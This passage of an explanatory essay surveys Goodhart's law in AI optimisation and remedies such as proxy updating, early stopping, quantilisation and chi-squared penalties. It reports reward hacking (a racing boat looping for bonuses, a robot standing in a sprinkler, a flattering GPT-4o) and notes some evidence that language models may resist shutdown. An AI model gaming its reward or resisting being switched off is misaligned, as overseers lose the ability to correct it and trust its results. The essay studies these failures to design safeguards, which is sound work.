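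*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains the mathematical result that behaviour alone can't reveal the preferences of someone who isn't perfectly rational. The paper describes a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner *p*, which is how she turns wants into actions. Together they determine her behaviour π, but they contain more information than π does, so different pairs can produce the same behaviour.

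A driver who takes the slowest route to work every day may enjoy the route and plan well, or she may want to arrive early and be consistently terrible at planning. In the extreme case, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner makes the description hardly any longer (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017). An observer who knew how the driver's planning goes wrong could work out what she wants, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

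One reader of Steiner's posts objected that he had only shown that true values are hard to find. A good description of what someone wants might exist even if no method reliably picks it out. The reader also defended assuming true values in arguments about Goodhart's law, because those arguments try to prove that something is impossible or dangerous, and such a proof is stronger if it grants the other side as much as it can. If a machine that pursues a proxy goes wrong even when people have definite values, it would hardly do better if they didn't.

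That defence works against anyone who thinks the problem is solved once a machine learns what people really want. But assuming that people have true values doesn't always make the machine's task easier, because it gives the machine a single target. Much of the pessimism comes from how small that target is. Steiner thinks a machine's values only need to fall within a blurry range that could reasonably be attributed to people. That may be easier, though he admits he hasn't solved the practical problems.

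### Proxy failure without a true utility

If Steiner is right, a proxy failure can't be a fall in the one true utility. Often this makes no difference. OpenAI once trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. The boat learned to circle, collecting the same three bonuses while crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Steiner says the designers were wrong about what the reward would lead to. Any sensible description of the designers' values would include wanting the boat to finish, so we needn't decide which description is true.

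For example, suppose every reasonable method of inferring residents' values gives speed a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and quiet the rest. A plan that adds 3 points of speed and removes 6 points of quiet changes utility by between −2.4 and −0.6. It is a loss under every method, so it is safe to call it a proxy failure. If the plan instead removes only 4 points of quiet, utility changes by between −1.2 and +0.2. Whether that is a failure depends on the method, and further research into residents' behaviour may never settle it. Neth's condition of Actual Balance doesn't need a complete ranking, so it can still be applied here.

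Steiner also thinks a machine behaves badly if it interprets people in a way they would reject. People have preferences about how others should understand them, and the resident with the petition might insist that her speeding doesn't represent what she wants. This is circular, since a machine has to infer those preferences too. Steiner accepts the circularity and thinks designers should learn how people want to be understood, because they can't derive the answer from neutral principles.

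The hardest cases arise when optimisation changes people so much that the methods no longer agree on anything. Steiner expects this in extreme states of the world and sees it as a reason to avoid them, since he doubts that they include a wonderful outcome. Value capture is a small, everyday version of this problem. The woman who walks on a sore ankle to reach 10,000 steps is succeeding by her present values but not by the values she had a year ago.

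### Which claims need which assumptions

| Assumption | Claims that need it | Cases where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy's errors run downward | Optimising a proxy ends up worse than doing nothing | The goal 2U − V; a world that starts out worse than the average of the states an optimiser might reach |
| Returns diminish | A machine unsure of its goal should divide its effort, even between goals that don't overlap | Armstrong's robot with linear rewards; deaths prevented; the expert strategy in a game |
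| More is always better | The best state lies on the Pareto front, so a proxy with the right attributes and weights can't overshoot | The commutes in Redmond and Mokhtarian's survey |
| Losing one value can ruin the rest | A nearly correct goal leads to a worthless future | Values that add up instead of multiplying; goals that are easy to satisfy; a proxy that is close to the goal in every state |
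| There is a true utility | A machine must hit one exact target; each proxy failure has a definite size | The resident who signs the petition and speeds; people whose values change under optimisation |

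## Ways to limit the damage without knowing the true goal

Designers rarely know whether returns diminish or in which direction a proxy errs, and averaging over candidate goals doesn't help if the right goal isn't among them. But designers can limit the damage by changing how a machine uses a proxy they know is imperfect.

Neth argues that a designer can't avoid writing down a goal just by ensuring that a machine's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of decision theory. A machine that obeys them maximises some utility function, but the axioms don't restrict which one, so a machine with perfectly consistent preferences could still kill everyone.

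### Changing the proxy over time

In an extension of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person look at the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. The best proxy depends on each attribute's sensitivity (extra utility divided by extra cost). At each interval, the person picks the most and least sensitive attributes for the proxy, and the machine trades only between those two and holds the rest fixed.

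On the website that ranks posts, for example, the most sensitive attribute is always the one with the lowest value. Suppose, as before, that advertising revenue and engagement start at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6. Each round lasts until the machine can't raise the sum of the two attributes any further.

| Round | Attributes traded | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
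|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Engagement and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

From the same start, the fixed proxy of revenue and engagement ended at 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that their rule always leads to the best possible state, given compactness and some conditions on the shapes of the utility and cost functions. As stated, though, the rule can stall when the least sensitive attribute is already at its minimum, because the machine can't reduce it any further. The person then has to pick a different pair.

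Neth's main objection is that the rule requires measurements that designers don't have, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. Rounds 2 and 4 put well-being into the proxy, but the website's designers had left it out because they couldn't measure it. Working out which attributes are most and least sensitive also requires knowledge of true utility, which the proxy is meant to stand in for, and a machine can't easily hold an attribute fixed if nobody can measure it.

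Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose a less demanding rule, in which the proxy includes as many of the most sensitive attributes as the designer can handle. The machine may change the other attributes as long as it wastes no resources. Near the starting point, any increase in this proxy also increases true utility. The designer has to replace the proxy before the order of sensitivities changes, so the machine must change the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

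On the website, revenue and engagement were the most sensitive attributes at the start, and optimising them raised true utility until all four attributes reached 5. Switching the machine off at that moment would have achieved the best possible total without ever including well-being in the proxy, but knowing when to do so would still have required a rough idea of the level of well-being. Neth accepts the broad lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent its failure.

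### Why the two rewards rise together and then part

A designer can also keep one proxy and stop optimising it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to work out when to stop.

A system's behaviour can be represented as a point in a space with many dimensions. Each coordinate records how often the system takes a particular action in a particular situation, with later actions counting for less. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a system earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The possible behaviours fill a solid shape with flat faces, and training moves the point through this shape towards a higher proxy reward.

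A walker in a fenced field faces a two-dimensional version of the problem. Suppose she wants to get as far as possible in a direction 60° east of north, but she is following instructions to go north. At first, each metre she walks takes her half a metre in the direction she wants. She then reaches a fence that runs north-west. Each metre she walks along it still takes her 0.71 metres north, but also 0.26 metres away from where she wants to go.

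The proxy and the true reward diverge in the same way. If the angle between them is less than 90° and the system starts inside the shape, training at first improves both. When the system reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. With each further turn, the proxy rises more slowly for the distance covered, which means a greater risk that the true reward is falling.

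The stopping rule follows from this. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward,

where the size is the amount the proxy would gain per unit of distance if nothing stood in the way. For the walker, that is one metre north per metre walked. Since sin 60° is 0.87, she should stop at the north-west fence, where she would gain only 0.71. If the fence had turned her only 20° west of north, she would have gained 0.94 and could safely have carried on.

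The rule guards against loss whichever reward within the angle θ is the true one, and it picks the stopping point with the best worst-case outcome, provided the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective that applies the same caution to every possible behaviour, not only those along one training path. For the walker, this objective would be her progress north minus 1.73 (the tangent of 60°) times the distance she ended up to the side.

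### How often the fall occurs and what stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as a system optimises a proxy. They trained systems in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and blended pairs of random rewards to make proxies at different angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

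This figure includes systems that fell back from a peak but still finished better than they started, so it doesn't measure how often the strong claim about Goodhart's law holds. It also depends on how the researchers generated the rewards. Rewards that people design for real tasks could fail more or less often.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses were so large because the rule stops training as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. The loss was usually smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

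The researchers had generated both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. A real designer has to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. If the estimate is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. If it is too low, the system may do as badly as one trained without early stopping. A designer who hasn't considered that residents value quiet will probably underestimate the angle between travel time and what residents want.

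### Stopping when things seem to get worse

Neth suggests a rule he calls "chill optimization", which requires less knowledge. The designer builds the best proxy she can and lets the machine optimise it until things seem to be getting worse overall. She then stops the machine, tries to build a better proxy and starts again. She needs to know whether true utility is going up or down, but she doesn't need to measure it.

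This rule can't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because true utility may start falling immediately. It limits the loss only if people notice the fall in time. OpenAI did so within days with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the model trained on legal questions got worse so early that only very frequent checks would have caught the decline.

Neth lists other difficulties. The harm may be delayed, as it was for the patients at the eye hospital. If the fall has some other cause, such as a flood, stopping the machine could make things worse. Institutions may have legal reasons to continue. An AI system may also resist being switched off. Neth says there is some evidence of this in current language models, though it is unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks that getting machines to accept being switched off is easier than building an ideal proxy for every state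 of the world.

### Quantilisation

Another approach limits how far a machine departs from behaviour that people already trust. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, summarises a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible action, for example how likely a human planner would be to choose it. A *quantiliser* ranks the actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top 10 per cent, or whatever share the designer sets.

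Suppose the city generates 10,000 traffic plans of the kind its engineers would draw up, and ten of them would be disastrous. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disastrous. In the worst case, the proxy ranks all ten disastrous plans highest. A machine that always took the highest-scoring plan would then certainly choose a disastrous one, but the quantiliser picks at random from the top 10 per cent, which contains 1,000 plans, so its chance of doing so is only 1 in 100.

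Picking from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. If the quantiliser picks from the top 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times. These limits apply to any harm, including one nobody has thought of. Taylor shows that quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

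Quantilization is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect this in some cases. Designers may forget to penalise some failures, but they will probably remember the mistakes they often make themselves. However, if the engineers' own plans routinely endanger cyclists, limiting the danger to ten times that level gives little protection.

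MIRI reports that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three particular decisions in a row, and a human planner would make each of them 1 time in 100. The planner would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. A machine that quantilises each decision separately, again from the top 10 per cent, could make each one up to 1 time in 10, and so cause the disaster up to once in a thousand attempts. The disaster is then up to 1,000 times as likely as with the human planner, whereas quantilising a single decision makes a bad outcome at most ten times as likely.

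Choosing the best of *n* answers from a language model has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely. Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which quality rose and then fell as *n* grew, is therefore a rough test of the same idea. Like the quantiliser's percentage, *n* sets how much risk the designer accepts for a higher proxy score.

### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

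Quantilisation does not specify how much a designer should trust the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base this on how well the proxy predicts the true reward under familiar behaviour. They call a proxy *correlated* if its correlation *r* with the true reward is above zero across the situations and actions that arise under a trusted *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This matches the strong claim about Goodhart's law, except that the comparison is with the base policy rather than with doing nothing.

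Their theorem gives the least that the new system can gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new system's behaviour has moved from the base policy. Q is how often the base policy meets a given situation and takes a given action there, and P is how often the new system does. The divergence is the average of P/Q − 1 over the new system's behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply if the new system does anything the base policy never does.

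Suppose *r* is 0.8, so that √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6. If a new system gains 0.9 on the proxy with a χ² of 1, its true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If it gains 1.1 on the proxy with a χ² of 4, the lower bound is about −0.13, so the true reward may have fallen.

The test for the walker had the same form, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − *r*²) is the sine of that angle. In both cases, a gain in the proxy is trustworthy only if it is large relative to how far the behaviour has moved. But a designer can estimate Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation from familiar behaviour alone, for example by asking passengers to judge ordinary journeys.

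Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a system to maximise its proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². This penalty differs in two ways from the KL penalty that companies use for language models.

The first difference is that the chi-squared penalty falls more heavily on rare behaviour than the KL penalty does. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, a model could keep the same gain in average reward and cut its KL divergence by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. The same change raises χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million, so the chi-squared penalty removes the incentive to make it.

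The second difference is that the new penalty covers the situations a system gets into as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a system that gave only slightly less insulin at each step still left patients with glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty based only on each dose would have been very small.

### Results in five settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four simulations and on one language model. Three of the simulations, on traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes, came from Pan and colleagues' work. In this version of the diabetes simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin, and the true reward was the patient's health. In the fourth simulation, a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants look watered from there. The table shows the true reward in each setting,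 where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |
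| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy did better than the base policy in every setting with the chi-squared penalty, and worse in every setting without a penalty. In traffic and diabetes, the penalised systems achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, they achieved only 11 per cent, because the best policy was very different from the base policy. A KL penalty on situations alone did somewhat better there (−10.24), so chi-squared isn't always the better choice.

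These results are for the best strength of each penalty, and finding that strength required the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the chi-squared penalty worked reasonably well over a wider range of strengths than the usual penalty.

The language-model result is the weakest. The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13, less than the variation between repeated runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they had found that this reward could be hacked too.

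Staying close to a trusted model can also fail to protect a particular attribute. One model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) lost nearly all its accuracy on factual questions despite a penalty for moving away from the trusted model. The penalty has to be strict enough to protect the behaviour that matters, and nobody can check that for an attribute they aren't measuring.

### Keeping several objectives apart

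The last group of remedies avoids adding all the values into one score. The simplest is a *constraint*, such as a minimum level of safety for every traffic plan, or Liu and colleagues' rule that a short answer received its reward only if it was also correct.

A constraint in effect raises an attribute's floor. Suppose the website's designers find a way to measure diversity and require it to be at least 4, but still can't measure well-being. The machine then ends with revenue and engagement at 6.48 each, diversity at 4 and well-being at zero. The total is 16.96, compared with 14.14 without the constraint. All of the improvement comes from diversity, and well-being is no better protected than before. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints simply move the difficulty to deciding what to constrain and how tightly.

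Another option, called *satisficing*, is to set a satisfactory level for each measure and let the machine stop when it reaches them all. If the website needs only 5 for revenue and 5 for engagement, the machine gains nothing by reducing diversity and well-being further once it reaches those levels. But the rule also allows a site that reaches both levels with no diversity or well-being left. MIRI mentions the further objection that a machine might build a maximiser as an effective way to reach a satisfactory level. A quantiliser would rarely do this if its base distribution gave such an action a very low probability.

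Designers can also use an *ensemble* of reward models and require an answer to do well on all of them. Suppose three models give an honest answer 6 points each, while an answer that exploits a flaw in the first model gets 20, 2 and 3. The honest answer has a lower average but a higher minimum. This method works when the models make different mistakes, but not when they share one. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, neither of the two reward models measured whether an answer was true. Neth makes the same point about any set of proxies, which can still miss a feature that nobody can measure.

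Finally, the machine can work out the Pareto front and let a person choose from it. She can pick the compromise between speed and safety that no weighted sum would select, and she doesn't have to state her weights in advance. But the front covers only the attributes the machine measures. Under the assumptions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, every plan on the front leaves all the unmeasured attributes at their lowest possible values, because any resources used on them could have improved the measured ones.

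A person looking at a map of a plan might well notice that it has no crossings, even if no measure counts them. That helps only if she can choose a plan that has some. The city should therefore also show her plans that are not on the front, including the present layout.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the designer needs to know | What it guarantees | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
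| Trade the most sensitive attribute against the least | Every attribute, and how much each matters now | The best possible state | None in theory |
| Stop at a calculated point | The largest possible angle between proxy and true reward | True reward doesn't fall during training | 10 to 44 per cent of reward on average in small simulations |
| Stop when things get worse | Whether true utility is rising or falling | A limited loss, if someone notices in time | Gains that a better proxy or more patience would have brought |
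| Quantilise | A source of actions with a low average cost | Expected cost at most ten times as high, for the top 10 per cent | The highest-scoring actions |
| Penalise unfamiliar behaviour | The proxy's correlation with the true reward under a trusted policy | A minimum true gain, which may be negative | About 15 to 89 per cent of the possible gain in three simulations |
| Keep objectives apart | A measure for each protected attribute, and often an acceptable level | Protection for those attributes only | Lower scores on the other measures |

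The remedy with the strongest guarantee requires almost complete knowledge of the true goal. Constraints require much less knowledge and are easy to explain and enforce, so they suit known dangers such as a missing school crossing. Early stopping, quantilisation and the chi-squared penalty can protect attributes that nobody has identified, but they do so by limiting how far the optimiser can push the proxy.

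A city whose streets are already safe and pleasant loses little by using these methods. If its streets are dangerous, the improvements it needs may be the unfamiliar plans that these methods make unlikely.
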